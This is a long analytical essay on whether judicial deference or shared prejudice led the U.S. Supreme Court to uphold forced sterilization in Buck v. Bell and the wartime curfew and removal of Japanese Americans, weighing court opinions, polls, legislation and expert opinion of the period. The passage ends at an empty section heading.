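# Did judicial deference or shared prejudice cause the eugenics and internment rulings?

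## The rulings and the two explanations

In 1927 the U.S. Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilize a young woman, Carrie Buck, against her will. The ruling gave legal backing to eugenics, the program of improving a population's heredity by controlling who has children. In 1943 and 1944 the Court allowed the Army to impose a nighttime curfew on Americans of Japanese ancestry and then to remove them from the West Coast, as part of what is now known as the Japanese American internment.

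People usually explain how the Court went so wrong in one of two ways. Some blame judges who would not second-guess legislators and generals. Others think the judges shared those officials' prejudices and would have ruled the same way without deferring to anyone. The two explanations point to different remedies. Judges who scrutinized the policies more closely and trusted their own judgment would have stopped both eugenics and internment if deference was the problem, but if prejudice was the problem, they would have approved them anyway, perhaps with more conviction.

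### Carrie Buck and the Virginia law

Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilization law in 1907. Virginia's dates from March 20, 1924, and applied to inmates of certain state institutions whom officials judged to have hereditary "insanity" or "imbecility." The Court's opinion, reprinted with notes in Teaching American History's *Buck v. Bell*, describes the procedure. The superintendent petitioned his institution's board and gave notice to the inmate and a guardian. The board held a hearing and kept a written record. Either side could then appeal to the county's Circuit Court, and then to the state's highest court.

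Buck had grown up with foster parents, whose nephew allegedly raped her, according to Encyclopedia Virginia's *Buck v. Bell (1927)*. In 1924 the state judged her promiscuous and "feebleminded", the period's word for people of supposedly low intelligence, and committed her to the State Colony for Epileptics and Feeble-Minded near Lynchburg, which also held her mother. Buck had a child outside marriage and was eighteen when the Circuit Court heard her case late that year. Supporters of sterilization meant it from the beginning as a test case, to get a U.S. Supreme Court ruling that would settle the matter for every state. The people who intended to sterilize Buck chose the guardian who appealed on her behalf.

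Buck's appeal relied on the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids a state to take away a person's liberty without due process of law or to deny anyone the equal protection of the laws (it must treat people in similar situations alike). Her side challenged the law itself rather than the hearings, arguing that a state may not take away certain liberties, however fair its procedures are. Lawyers call this doctrine substantive due process. Her side also objected that Virginia sterilized people in institutions but not similar people outside them.

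On May 2, 1927, the Court rejected both arguments by 8 to 1. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote the majority opinion, partly in the language of deference to the legislature's findings and partly in open support of the policy. Justice Pierce Butler dissented without giving reasons. John Bell, the colony's superintendent, sterilized Buck on October 19. DocsTeach, a website of historical documents for teachers, identifies her as the first person Virginia sterilized involuntarily under the law. Thirty-one states eventually had similar programs, which sterilized almost 70,000 people, about 20,000 of them in California.

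### Curfew, removal and detention

Japan attacked the American naval base at Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941. On February 19, 1942, President Franklin Roosevelt issued Executive Order 9066, which let military commanders mark out areas and exclude "any or all persons" from them. The order named no ethnic group. On March 21, Congress made it a crime to disobey a commander's restrictions. Three days later, Lieutenant General J. L. DeWitt, the commander on the West Coast, proclaimed a curfew from 8 p.m. to 6 a.m. The curfew also applied to German and Italian aliens, but the only United States citizens it applied to were those of Japanese ancestry.

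DeWitt then issued 108 exclusion orders that removed people of Japanese ancestry from the coast, district by district. The Army sent them to temporary "assembly centers" and from there to "relocation centers" run by a new civilian agency, the War Relocation Authority. About 112,000 people of Japanese descent had been living in the three Pacific states, roughly two-thirds of them citizens. The relocation centers took in 108,503.

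Three cases tested these measures. Gordon Hirabayashi, a citizen born in Seattle, was in his last year at the University of Washington and had never been to Japan. He stayed out after curfew on May 9, 1942, and then failed to report for removal, because he believed that complying would waive his rights as an American. A jury convicted him on both counts, and the judge gave him concurrent sentences of three months on each. Because the sentences were concurrent, the U.S. Supreme Court could uphold one conviction without reviewing the other. In *Hirabayashi v. United States* (1943), it unanimously upheld the curfew conviction and did not rule on the removal.

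Fred Korematsu, also a citizen, stayed in San Leandro, California, after an exclusion order covered his home. One proclamation had forbidden him to leave the wider military area, and a later order forbade him to remain in it outside an assembly center. On December 18, 1944, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld his conviction by a vote of six to three in *Korematsu v. United States*. Writing for the majority, Justice Hugo Black ruled only on the order to leave and declined to decide whether the government could lawfully detain Korematsu afterwards. FindLaw's *Korematsu v. United States Case Summary* overstates the ruling by treating it as approval of the relocation centers.

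The U.S. Supreme Court took up the detention question the same day in *Ex parte Mitsuye Endo* (1944). Endo, whom the Army had removed from Sacramento, petitioned for habeas corpus, the procedure by which a court orders the release of someone held unlawfully. The government conceded that she was loyal. Justice William O. Douglas, writing for the Court, ordered her unconditional release because neither the President nor Congress had given the War Relocation Authority power to hold a citizen whose loyalty it admitted. He did not decide whether the Constitution allowed her detention.

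### Deferring is different from agreeing

*Disastrously Misunderstood* (Justl, 2009), a study of the wartime cases, defines judicial deference, in substance, as a judge's decision to adopt another official's conclusion instead of reaching an independent one. The judge must be free to disagree, since a judge with no choice isn't deferring.

Suppose two judges review an order from a general who says that saboteurs threaten a harbor. The first reads the reports and decides that the general is right. The second doesn't examine the reports, reasoning that generals know more about harbors than judges do. Both uphold the order, but only the second has deferred to the general. If the reports were worthless, only the first judge had a chance of finding out.

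Justl thinks much writing on the wartime cases misses this, and criticizes Eugene Rostow in particular, who attacked the rulings in the *Yale Law Journal* in 1945 and whose account became the standard one. On Justl's reading, Rostow saw two possibilities: the Court could demand a proper factual record and strike the program down, or it could defer and uphold it. He left out a third, in which the justices judge the matter for themselves and agree with the Army. Justl is plainly right that this is logically possible, but whether it describes the justices of 1943 and 1944 depends on whether they accepted the Army's view of the threat, its choice of response, or both.

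American judges who defer to legislatures often invoke a rule that the Harvard law professor James Bradley Thayer set out in 1893. In *The Origin and Scope of the American Doctrine of Constitutional Law*, Thayer wrote that a court may disregard a statute only when the lawmakers' mistake is "so clear that it is not open to rational question." Under this rule, even a judge who concludes that a law violates the Constitution must uphold the law if a rational legislator could have thought otherwise. Thayer reasoned that the Constitution often allows several readings and leaves the choice among them to the legislature.

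Moyn and Stern (2025), in *To Save Democracy from Juristocracy*, trace Thayer's rule to his anger at judges who were blocking Congress after the Civil War. He did not devise it to shield bigotry. In October 1883 the Supreme Court struck down the Civil Rights Act of 1875, and within months Thayer was arguing in print that courts should generally accept Congress's judgment of what the Constitution permits. He believed a mass electorate would learn from its mistakes better than any governing elite would. Deference can therefore help minorities as well as harm them. When the legislature is less prejudiced than the judges, a court that defers does more for minorities than one that trusts its own judgment.

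### The case for each explanation

According to the deference explanation, judges upheld the eugenics and internment policies because they declined to second-guess legislatures or the military. In this account, officials' prejudice shaped the policies, and judges may have shared that prejudice, but it did not decide their rulings.

Considerable evidence supports the deference explanation. Thayer's ideas influenced Holmes, Louis Brandeis and Felix Frankfurter. Holmes wrote *Buck* and Brandeis joined him; Frankfurter voted with the majority in both wartime cases. In *Korematsu* Frankfurter added that finding the Army's measures constitutional did not mean approving of them: "That is their business, not ours." A judge who thinks that way can uphold a policy he dislikes. In the wartime cases, judges also had a second reason to defer, their ignorance of the facts. Justice Robert Jackson pointed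 out in his dissent that no court had taken evidence on whether the removal was necessary. The majority was relying on DeWitt's own unsworn account, which nobody had cross-examined, and Jackson doubted that courts could ever evaluate military decisions much better.

Thayer's view of deference fits these rulings less well than it seems to, though. Moyn and Stern find that he was much more tolerant of courts reviewing state laws than acts of Congress, although he wavered on this. The law in *Buck* was a state law, and the exclusion order in *Korematsu* came from a general. Justices who deferred in these cases went further than Thayer had clearly asked, and an account of the rulings also needs to explain why.

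According to the shared-prejudice explanation, judges ruled as they did because they shared the prejudices of the lawmakers and officials they reviewed. On this view, the justices believed, like many educated people of their day, that heredity made some families a burden on the state, or that Japanese ancestry was itself a reason for suspicion, so they had no doubts to suppress and would have voted the same way without appealing to deference. Holmes's line "Three generations of imbeciles are enough" does not sound like reluctant deference to a legislature.

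Thayer's rule depends on the judge's own sense of what is rational, and a judge who shares a prejudice will find it rational. Justice Frank Murphy's dissent in *Korematsu* shows how much the result depends on the judge's own views. Murphy accepted that the Army deserved wide discretion, and he proposed a lenient test under which the exclusion needed only some reasonable relation to the danger of invasion, sabotage and espionage. He found none, because he rejected the premise that a person's ancestry is any evidence of their loyalty. If one justice could dissent under a lenient standard, the standard by itself did not force the others to uphold the order. Moyn and Stern also argue that judges too easily follow self-restraint in rhetoric only. Deferential language in an opinion may describe how the judge decided, or it may be a respectable way to present a conclusion the judge already held.

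Evidence that officials were prejudiced is weaker support for the shared-prejudice explanation than it first appears, because both explanations begin with prejudiced officials. Murphy called the decision a "legalization of racism" and traced the removal to years of half-truths spread by people with racial and economic motives. In 1983 a federal commission blamed the removal on "race prejudice, war hysteria, and a failure of political leadership", as FindLaw reports. These findings are about the officials and the interest groups that lobbied them. Rostow said much the same about the officials but blamed the Court for deferring, so only evidence about the judges can tell the two explanations apart.

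### How to tell them apart

Imagine four judges reviewing a law that rests on a prejudice. They differ in whether they defer and in whether they share the prejudice. In their pure forms, the two explanations predict these outcomes:

| | Judge shares the prejudice | Judge does not share it |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge defers** | Deference explanation: law stands. Shared-prejudice explanation: law stands. | Deference explanation: law stands. Shared-prejudice explanation: law falls. |
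| **Judge does not defer** | Deference explanation: law falls. Shared-prejudice explanation: law stands. | Deference explanation: law falls. Shared-prejudice explanation: law falls. |

Most critics would put the majorities in *Buck* and *Korematsu* in the top-left cell, which doesn't help us choose between the two explanations. Rereading those decisions therefore can't settle the argument. We need to look at prejudiced judges who insist on deciding independently and unprejudiced judges who defer. If outcomes change with the degree of deference while prejudice stays fixed, that supports the deference explanation. If they change with prejudice while deference stays fixed, that supports the shared-prejudice explanation.

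Two of the predictions look strained. The deference explanation predicts that a prejudiced judge who does not defer will strike the law down. Looking at the evidence might defeat the prejudice, since a judge can dislike a group and still notice that nobody has proved anything against it. The shared-prejudice explanation predicts that an unprejudiced judge who defers will strike the law down, but a judge who truly adopts the legislature's conclusion would not. This prediction requires deference to be shallow, so that judges drop it once they meet a policy they find repugnant.

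No historical comparison fully separates deference from prejudice, but in some the two factors vary by different amounts. Comparing *Korematsu* and *Endo* gives some support to the deference explanation, but not much. The same nine justices decided both cases on the same day, so their prejudices can hardly have changed in between, and nobody had questioned the loyalty of either citizen. Yet Korematsu lost and Endo won. Deference might explain the difference, since Douglas stressed that a civilian agency was holding Endo and so no question of military law arose. But the Court also judged Korematsu's exclusion as of May 1942, in the first months of the war, and Endo's detention as it stood in late 1944. Endo could also win on the wording of orders and statutes, so the justices did not have to rule against a wartime President on constitutional grounds.

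The Court may also have upheld these measures only because its members both shared the prejudice and deferred. In that case, the law stands only in the top-left cell, where both causes are present, and removing either one would have changed the result. It then makes no sense to ask which cause was the real one. Alternatively, either cause may have been enough alone. The law then stands in three of the four cells, and making the judges less deferential without changing their prejudices would not have changed the result.

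The bottom-right cell allows for a third cause, false information. Under both explanations, a judge who neither defers nor shares the prejudice will strike the law down, but such a judge could still uphold it if misled about the facts. Teaching American History notes that most of what the Court recited about Carrie Buck was wrong, and according to Justl, scholars agree that the government deliberately withheld important evidence in the wartime cases. With a true record, the same justices might have voted differently, even if they were just as deferential and prejudiced.

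## How widely the prejudices were shared: polls, votes and expert opinion

On sterilization, at least, a judge could have found plenty of respectable dissent. The shared-prejudice explanation would be more convincing if legislators, governors, scientists and the public had all thought alike.

### Sterilization laws and their opponents

In 1909, Washington, California and Connecticut followed Indiana in passing sterilization laws, according to *Progress in Sterilization Legislation* (1913), a digest for doctors. Iowa passed its first in 1911. Cohen writes in *Imbeciles*, a history of the Buck case, that twenty-eight of the forty-eight states had such laws by 1931.

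The 1931 figure overstates how much agreement existed when the Court ruled in 1927, because the ruling helped to produce that figure. Nine states enacted sterilization laws in 1929, three of them for the first time, and five did so in 1931. States also began using existing laws. Cohen reports 322 sterilizations of institutionalized people in 1925, and 2,362 in 1928 and 1929 combined.

Before the ruling, advocates complained that the public did not support them. After a sterilization bill passed the Texas House and died in the Senate, Bogart (1913), in *Sterilizing the Unfit*, blamed lack of time and party politics, but added that states rarely passed such a law without a second campaign because people had to be educated first. Two decades later Leon Whitney, a leading eugenicist, was still writing in *The Case for Sterilization* (1934) that sterilization had been only a strange or sensational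 term to the average American.

In a November 1913 referendum, Oregon's voters rejected a sterilization law by roughly 53,000 votes to 42,000. The legislature passed another in 1917 anyway, so a state's laws are a poor guide to what its people wanted.

Some governors also refused to sign sterilization bills. Nebraska's governor vetoed one in 1913, calling it an experiment "more in keeping with the pagan age than with the teachings of Christianity," according to Teaching American History's *The Progressive Era*. Nebraska enacted a law two years later. Pennsylvania never enacted one, and its governor, Samuel Pennypacker, had given the most thorough objections in 1905, two years before Indiana passed its law.

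Pennypacker accepted much of the vocabulary of his time and wrote of "feeble-minded and imbecile children" without embarrassment. But his veto message objected to the bill on grounds that his contemporaries could also have seen. He pointed out that parents had entrusted these children to institutions for training, and that the bill would let surgeons experiment on them for the benefit of society, without anyone's consent. He also thought the plan would fail, because idiocy had many causes that nobody understood and the inmates were the people least likely to have children. Nurses watched them and kept the sexes apart, and one institution had recorded three births in ten years. He added that some patients would die of infection.

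Governors are a useful comparison because, unlike judges following Thayer's rule, they may veto a bill they think is wrong without asking whether a rational legislator could disagree. Some governors vetoed sterilization bills, but many states enacted sterilization laws, and most of those laws had a governor's signature. That officials who were free to use their own judgment often approved is modest support for the shared-prejudice explanation. It is only modest because governors also have to think about votes and legislative bargains.

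Even the people who wrote the laws may not have believed in them. Aubrey Strode drafted Virginia's statute and defended it before the Supreme Court, yet Cohen finds little evidence that he was a great believer in sterilization. In 1921 Strode talked the state's hospital board out of seeking a law, and after his victory he almost never spoke about the subject. Thompson (2004), in *Silent Protest*, instead describes him as having campaigned for sterilization laws for years alongside the superintendent of Buck's institution. Historians who have Strode's papers and his own later account still disagree about what he thought, and a legislator's vote alone is much weaker evidence of belief.

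### Catholic opposition

The only large organized opposition came from the Catholic Church. Thompson traces it to 1915, when a Chicago doctor, Harry Haiselden, let a disabled newborn die rather than operate and defended his decision on eugenic grounds. Prominent progressives, lawyers and doctors backed him. Catholic spokesmen disagreed with him in eighty percent of their recorded statements. In 1930, three years after *Buck*, Pope Pius XI formally condemned compulsory sterilization in the encyclical *Casti Connubii*, arguing that the state has no power over the bodies of people who have committed no crime.

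Catholics could help stop legislation even where they were a small minority. Cohen credits them with a major part in defeating a bill in New Jersey, where they were about 26 percent of the population, and with helping to defeat four in a row in Colorado, where they were about 12 percent. Several Ohio bills failed the same way. Other opponents were less organized. Kentucky's legislature voted down a bill even after *Buck* had removed any serious doubt that the U.S. Constitution allowed such laws.

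Protestant and Jewish clergy were often friendlier to eugenics, though usually to a milder form of it. The New York ministers and rabbis whom the *New York Times* covered in 1913 wanted couples to show health certificates before marrying. A person could favor eugenics in general and still object to sterilizing people without their consent, so the long lists of famous supporters in histories of the period don't show who backed forced sterilization. Teaching American History, for example, names Theodore Roosevelt, W. E. B. Du Bois and Margaret Sanger, the birth control campaigner, among the backers of eugenics.

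A *Fortune* magazine poll in 1937 found that about two-thirds of Americans favored compulsory sterilization of "mental defectives" and 63 percent favored it for habitual criminals, while 15 percent opposed both. The wording presupposed that doctors could reliably identify "mental defectives," which was disputed. The poll also came ten years after *Buck*, in which the Supreme Court ruled sterilization constitutional and Oliver Wendell Holmes defended it as sensible. National polling of this kind began only in the mid-1930s, so we have no comparable figure for 1927.

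### What scientists and doctors believed

Eugenics had support from leading experts. *To the Rescue* (1915), a note in a medical journal, lists the board that supervised the Eugenics Record Office, the movement's research center on Long Island. Alexander Graham Bell chaired the board, and its members included the Johns Hopkins pathologist William Welch and the Yale economist Irving Fisher. The office's founder, Charles Davenport, had two Harvard degrees, as Harvard Magazine's *Harvard's eugenics era* (2016) notes, and his ideas helped bring about Carrie Buck's sterilization. Across the Atlantic, *The Sterilisation of the Unfit* (1913) conceded that doctors were not unanimous but reported that a large number believed feeblemindedness and insanity were hereditary.

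Some judges had joined the eugenics movement themselves. The Municipal Court of Chicago published the standard reference work on sterilization law, *Eugenical Sterilization in the United States* (Laughlin, 1922), and the court's psychopathic laboratory employed Harry Laughlin as "Eugenics Associate." Laughlin later testified for Virginia in *Buck*. After the ruling, the Chicago court's chief justice, Harry Olson, wrote that the American people owed Laughlin thanks. Olson was not deferring to anyone, which makes him a good example of the kind of judge the shared-prejudice explanation describes, although as a city judge he had no part in deciding *Buck*.

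Doubters were fewer and often quieter. In *The Supreme Court in Context*, the law professor Edward Rubin (2016) describes many of them. He writes that British eugenicists were much more cautious than American ones, and that one of them, David Heron, called the American literature fallacious and dangerous. Bell grew uneasy with his colleagues' enthusiasm and gradually withdrew. The U.S. Army declined to sort recruits by a eugenicist's intelligence tests. Clarence Darrow, perhaps the most famous lawyer in the country, attacked the whole program in print in 1926. Thompson adds Walter Fernald, a distinguished specialist who argued that most feebleminded people were neither promiscuous nor criminal, and that the bad behavior of the rest did not have genetic causes. His argument bore directly on the case against Buck, because officials had condemned her partly for her supposed immorality.

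But much of the criticism that historians often quote came too late for the justices to read. The Johns Hopkins biologist Raymond Pearl, a former eugenicist, published his attack in the fall of 1927, months after the decision. Thompson dates the retractions by two eminent psychologists, Henry Goddard and Carl Brigham, to shortly after *Buck*. The American Neurological Association did not set up its committee on sterilization until 1934. According to The New Atlantis, the committee found no scientific basis for a sterilization program. Its recommendations, reprinted in Time's *Sterilization Flayed*, said that any law should be voluntary. The country's sterilization programs still continued until after the Second World War.

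Cohen thinks that scientists in the early years had generally kept silent. If he is right, the apparent consensus in 1927 was partly the view of a vocal minority of eminent people whom most of their colleagues had not bothered to contradict. A judge reading the literature could easily have missed this. A judge who asked the doubters to testify would have been more likely to notice it, but Buck's own lawyer called no expert witnesses at her trial.

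### Was *Buck* wrong by the standards of 1927?

Legal scholars disagree about whether this state of opinion excuses the Court. Victoria Nourse argues in *Buck v. Bell: A Constitutional Tragedy from a Lost World* (2011) that it does not. She grants that eugenic assumptions were widespread but still calls the decision "utterly lawless." She finds no constitutional text in the five-paragraph opinion, nor any principle drawn from it, and reads Holmes as treating Buck's claims with contempt. The Catholic magazine Commonweal had also complained that the Court did not even mention the claim about Buck's right to life.

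Edward Larson, a historian and lawyer, replied to Nourse in the same law review with *Putting Buck v. Bell in Scientific and Historical Context* (2011). He argues that eugenics was gaining support in the 1920s, that American science and medicine broadly backed it, and that legislatures, lawyers and judges followed the experts. He concludes that a properly enacted law with fair procedures should have survived a constitutional challenge. In his view, the tragedy was procedural, because Buck never received the hearing that Virginia's statute promised her and would not have been sterilized if the facts had come out at trial as they should have.

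Larson is more convincing about the direction of opinion than about its unity. Sterilization laws and operations did increase during the 1920s, and most of the scientific retreat from eugenics came later. But Oregon's voters, the governors who vetoed bills, and the Catholic campaigns show that many people knew what the experts said and were unconvinced. Larson's argument works best if we count only the opinions of doctors and scientists.

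His account also supports the shared-prejudice explanation less than it appears to, because judges who "took their cue" from medicine did not necessarily hold any view about heredity themselves. They may have trusted medical experts much as a deferential judge trusts a legislature, although the deference explanation concerns officials, which doctors are not. Nourse's reading is harder to reconcile with the deference explanation. Deference is a legal doctrine with its own rules and precedents, so if the opinion had hardly any law in it, Holmes was probably not reluctantly applying Thayer's rule. Her argument does not prove that he was prejudiced, but it is hard to explain contempt for a litigant as deference to a legislature.

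Rubin asks the more general question of when we may fairly blame people in the past for holding the views of their time. He contrasts sterilization with slavery in the ancient world. On his account, no thinker before modern times condemned slavery as such, so it makes little sense to blame Aristotle for failing to. Rubin thinks most people probably supported compulsory sterilization in 1927, but others were openly arguing against it, and a judge could agree with them without inventing a new morality.

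Rubin argues from this that the justices failed in a duty that applied even by the standards of 1927. Anyone about to impose serious harm should check the factual basis for it by the best method their society has, which by the twentieth century was natural science. Rubin does not expect the justices to have known that eugenics was pseudoscience, but he thinks they should have known that scientists were disputing it. He adds that they could have seen how much harm sterilization does without any science, because most of them could consult their own feelings about having children. He calls Holmes's line about three generations a sign of "mental slovenliness."

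This part of Rubin's argument fits the deference explanation fairly well, because slovenliness is a failure to examine the evidence. It doesn't show what the justices would have concluded if they had examined it. A justice who read both sides in 1927 would have found Fernald and Darrow against eugenics, and Welch, Fisher and most of American medicine for it. Someone who already believed that the poor were breeding too fast could have read all of it carefully and sided with the majority.

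Rubin's second argument seems weaker. He says that people should be on the "evolving" edge of social norms, that the trend since the late eighteenth century had been toward treating each person's body as their own, and that the Court should have seen this. But eugenicists also thought they were on the advancing edge, and we can tell they were wrong because we know how norms later changed. Teaching American History describes eugenics as a progressive reform that appealed to science and the common good. Its opponents were disproportionately Catholics and conservative Protestants, whom many educated people regarded as behind the times.

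### Support for removing Japanese Americans

Fewer influential people spoke up for Japanese Americans in 1942. In a national poll that March, 93 percent of respondents supported moving Japanese aliens away from the Pacific coast, and 1 percent opposed it. For American-born citizens of Japanese descent, support fell to 59 percent and opposition rose to 25 percent.

The second result is the relevant one for the Court, because Gordon Hirabayashi and Fred Korematsu were both citizens. About a month after the President authorized the policy, while the United States was losing in the Pacific, a quarter of the public thought the government should not move citizens like them. Most Americans who had an opinion sided with the Army, but the idea that citizenship should matter was familiar to ordinary people.

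As with the *Fortune* poll, the timing makes it hard to say whether opinion drove the policy or followed it. Francis Biddle, Roosevelt's Attorney General, doubted in his memoirs twenty years later that most people, even on the West Coast, had wanted the removal, apart from the press and the interest groups. Biddle had reason to remember it that way, since he had opposed the removal unsuccessfully.

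Politicians were less divided than the people polled. On February 13, members of Congress from the Pacific states urged the President to remove everyone of Japanese ancestry, including citizens. In March, Congress took up a bill making it a crime to disobey the military's restrictions, and both houses passed it by voice vote after brief debate. Senator Robert Taft of Ohio called it the sloppiest criminal law he had ever seen, but he was objecting to its vague drafting, and he let it pass.

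The best-placed objectors worked in the Justice Department. Biddle told Roosevelt that mass removal was unnecessary. J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, advised Biddle that the demand for it rested on public and political pressure more than on facts. Two of Biddle's subordinates, James Rowe and Edward Ennis, fought the War Department's plan until mid-February, when Biddle gave way. He later explained that he had regarded the decision as a matter of military judgment and, once the President had made it, had not thought he should oppose it further.

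The two explanations disagree most sharply about an official who did not accept the policy's premise but deferred anyway. Biddle is the closest example in the political branches, and the policy went ahead. As an adviser, he could not strike it down as a court could, but his conduct makes it easier to believe that a justice might have deferred in the same way.

When western governors met federal officials at Salt Lake City in April 1942, most refused to accept the evacuees or wanted them under guard. Ralph Carr, the governor of Colorado, said that his state would take them and defended their rights as citizens. He narrowly lost a race for the U.S. Senate that November. An elected official could therefore hold Carr's view in 1942, but had reason to think it would hurt his career. Federal judges risked much less because they serve for life.

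### Does the Court follow the majority?

In *Decision-Making in a Democracy* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl gave a more general reason to expect rulings like these. He argued that the Supreme Court's policy views are "never for long out of line" with those of the national lawmaking majority, the coalition that controls Congress and the presidency. He attributed this to appointments. A new justice had joined the Court every twenty-two months on average, so a president could expect to name about two per term, and presidents seldom choose people hostile to their policies.

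Dahl tested this with every case in 167 years in which the Court had held a provision of federal law unconstitutional. He found 78 cases, covering 86 provisions. Slightly over half of the cases came more than four years after the law was enacted, when the coalition that passed it had often lost power. When the Court did strike down an important measure that the current majority cared about, Congress usually got its way eventually. Dahl concluded that a minority facing a determined national majority should not expect much help from the Court.

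The internment cases fit Dahl's theory closely. By 1943 Roosevelt had appointed seven of the nine justices and promoted an eighth, Harlan Stone, to Chief Justice. *Buck* fits less well, because Dahl counted only federal laws and *Buck* upheld a Virginia law. There was also no national majority for compulsory sterilization in 1927. States were divided, and Congress had passed no sterilization law.

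This omission was one of Jonathan Casper's main objections to Dahl in *The Supreme Court and National Policy Making* (1976). Casper argued that leaving out state and local laws made Dahl miss many of the cases in which the Court protected unpopular people. He also found that the Court had struck down federal provisions more often in the years after Dahl wrote.

Thomas Marshall, in *Public Opinion and the Supreme Court* (1989), compared the Court's decisions since the mid-1930s with polls on the same questions and found that somewhat more than three-fifths agreed with the public. William Mishler and Reginald Sheehan, in *The Supreme Court as a Countermajoritarian Institution?* (1993), found that from 1956 the Court's decisions followed shifts in the public's general liberalism or conservatism with a lag of about five years, but that this relationship broke down in the 1980s. The Court usually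 agrees with the public, but it disagrees often enough that nobody could have predicted *Buck* or *Korematsu* from polls alone.

None of these studies can establish why the Court and the public agree. Lee Epstein and Andrew Martin acknowledged this in the title of their 2010 paper, *Does Public Opinion Influence the Supreme Court? Possibly Yes (But We're Not Sure Why)*. Justices might follow the public, or the same events might change the minds of both. In *Buck* and *Korematsu*, the Court might also have agreed with the public because it deferred to elected officials who did. We should therefore expect Dahl's finding whether the cause was deference or shared prejudice.

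The polls can settle little, as a rough calculation shows. In March 1942, about 70 percent of people who gave an opinion favored moving citizens of Japanese descent. Nine people drawn at random from everyone who gave an opinion would on average split about six to three in favor, as the Court did in *Korematsu*. By the same calculation, the 1937 figures on "mental defectives" would produce about seven votes out of nine for sterilization, and *Buck* got eight. This similarity could mean that the justices simply voted as ordinary Americans would have. The splits also count slightly against the idea that they all deferred regardless of their own views, since the votes would then have been unanimous.

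The justices differed greatly from the public that pollsters surveyed. They were elderly lawyers, all white men, and most had spent decades thinking about when courts should overrule legislatures. Pollsters of the period let interviewers choose whom to question as long as they filled certain quotas, and their samples had too few women, Black people and poor people. Correcting for that would make the polls represent the country better, but might make them a worse guide to the justices' views. Pollsters also asked whether people approved of a policy, while the justices had to decide whether the Constitution allowed it.

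## What the justices in Buck v. Bell wrote and how they voted in other cases

The *Buck* opinion, a few letters, and the nine justices' votes in other cases from the same period are better evidence of their thinking than any poll.

### Holmes's opinion

Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote the opinion in only five paragraphs, which fill about three pages of the official report. In the first three, he stated the dispute, described Carrie Buck and the Virginia statute, and went through the hearings and appeals. In the fourth, he answered her claim that Virginia could not lawfully sterilize her, and in the fifth, he answered her equal protection claim.

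In part of the opinion, Holmes reported Virginia's beliefs without adopting them. The statute "recites," he wrote, that the operation is safe, that many inmates would be a menace if released but could support themselves once sterilized, and that heredity plays an important part in insanity and imbecility. But he stated as fact that Buck, her mother and her daughter were "feeble minded."

Holmes's most deferential sentence comes in the middle of the fourth paragraph. Given what the legislature had declared and what the Virginia court had found about Buck, he wrote, "we cannot say as matter of law that the grounds do not exist." In that sentence he claimed only that the justices were in no position to declare the eugenicists wrong, which is close to Thayer's rule. It is also ordinary for an appeals court, which hears no witnesses, to rely on a trial court's findings about one person.

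Holmes wrote that the Court could not say "as matter of law that the grounds do not exist." A judge who was only deferring could have stopped there, but Holmes added his own conclusion that if the grounds exist "they justify the result." A judge might trust a legislature on whether imbecility is hereditary, because that is a question of fact. But Holmes spent only half a sentence on what Buck had asked the Court to decide, which was whether heredity is a good enough reason to operate on a woman against her will.

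Holmes then argued for the policy. He wrote that the public welfare may call on the best citizens for their lives, so it would be strange if it could not ask a smaller sacrifice of people who "already sap the strength of the State." He called it "better for all the world" to stop the unfit from having children than to execute those children for crime or let them starve. He ended with the line about three generations of imbeciles. He did not attribute any of these arguments to Virginia. Of the ten sentences in the paragraph, four set out the dispute and the findings, one expresses deference, one cites a precedent, and four argue for sterilization.

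### The vaccination precedent

Holmes relied on *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), in which the Court upheld a law requiring smallpox vaccination. In a passage that Teaching American History quotes, the Court reasoned that constitutional liberty does not free anyone from all restraint, because organized society depends on many restraints for the common good. Massachusetts could therefore require vaccination under its police power, a state's general power to regulate for health, safety, morals and welfare. Holmes wrote that the principle behind compulsory vaccination "is broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes."

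Holmes took the comparison between vaccination and sterilization from Virginia's lawyer, Aubrey Strode, who had told the Court that both were surgical operations that protected the individual and society. Strode added that courts had upheld vaccination rules that covered only schoolchildren, which helped him explain why Virginia sterilized only people in institutions.

The two laws were much less alike than Strode suggested. As Josh Blackman points out in Reason, the penalty for refusing vaccination in Massachusetts was five dollars, so someone who objected could pay and remain unvaccinated. Holmes must have known this, since he had joined the decision. Virginia gave Buck no such choice. Smallpox also spreads from person to person, while the danger from Buck lay in children she had not conceived and depended on a disputed theory of heredity. History of Vaccines, which defends vaccination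 mandates, calls the citation a misuse because the link between sterilization and public health was "speculative, weak."

*Jacobson* gave the justices a respectable reason to defer. In 1922 a unanimous Court relied on it to let a Texas city keep an unvaccinated girl out of school. Louis Brandeis wrote in the opinion that officials needed broad discretion to protect public health. Six of the eight justices who later voted for Virginia were already on the Court. A justice who thought of sterilization as a health measure would have been used to deferring. But one who doubted eugenics would not have put sterilization in the same category as vaccination, so even the choice of precedent depended partly on what a justice believed about heredity.

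Buck's lawyer, Irving Whitehead, argued from a different principle, which he called bodily integrity. He quoted a statement that the Constitution protects "all those limbs and faculties by which life is enjoyed" and told the justices that their own Court had said so in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), but the words come from Justice Stephen Field's dissent in that case. *Commonweal* pointed out that Whitehead had cited no Supreme Court decision in Buck's favor.

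Whitehead's stronger argument was about where the ruling might lead. If Virginia won, he said, a state's power to rid itself of citizens it thought undesirable would have no set limit. A "reign of doctors" would begin, and officials would add new classes of people to the law, perhaps even races. Holmes did not answer this argument. He never said what the principle of compulsory vaccination was, so a reader can't tell what it would not cover.

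### The equal protection claim

Whitehead also argued that Virginia had divided a single class of people by sterilizing only those in institutions. Holmes dismissed this as "the usual last resort of constitutional arguments." He wrote that a legislature may start with the people it can reach and extend the policy as its means allow. He added that once the institutions had sterilized and released some inmates, they could admit others, and so "the equality aimed at will be more nearly reached."

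The argument that a legislature may deal with a problem in stages is conventional and deferential. Holmes's remark about equality is stranger, because he was proposing to remedy the unequal treatment by sterilizing more people, which makes sense only to someone who has accepted the law's goal.

Holmes was willing to enforce the equal protection clause when he thought a violation was obvious, but he saw no such violation in Buck's case. Eight weeks before *Buck*, he wrote for a unanimous Court in *Nixon v. Herndon* that Texas had violated the clause by barring Black voters from the Democratic primary. States could do "a good deal of classifying that it is difficult to believe rational," he wrote, but they could not deny a vote because of color.

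### What the justices wrote in private

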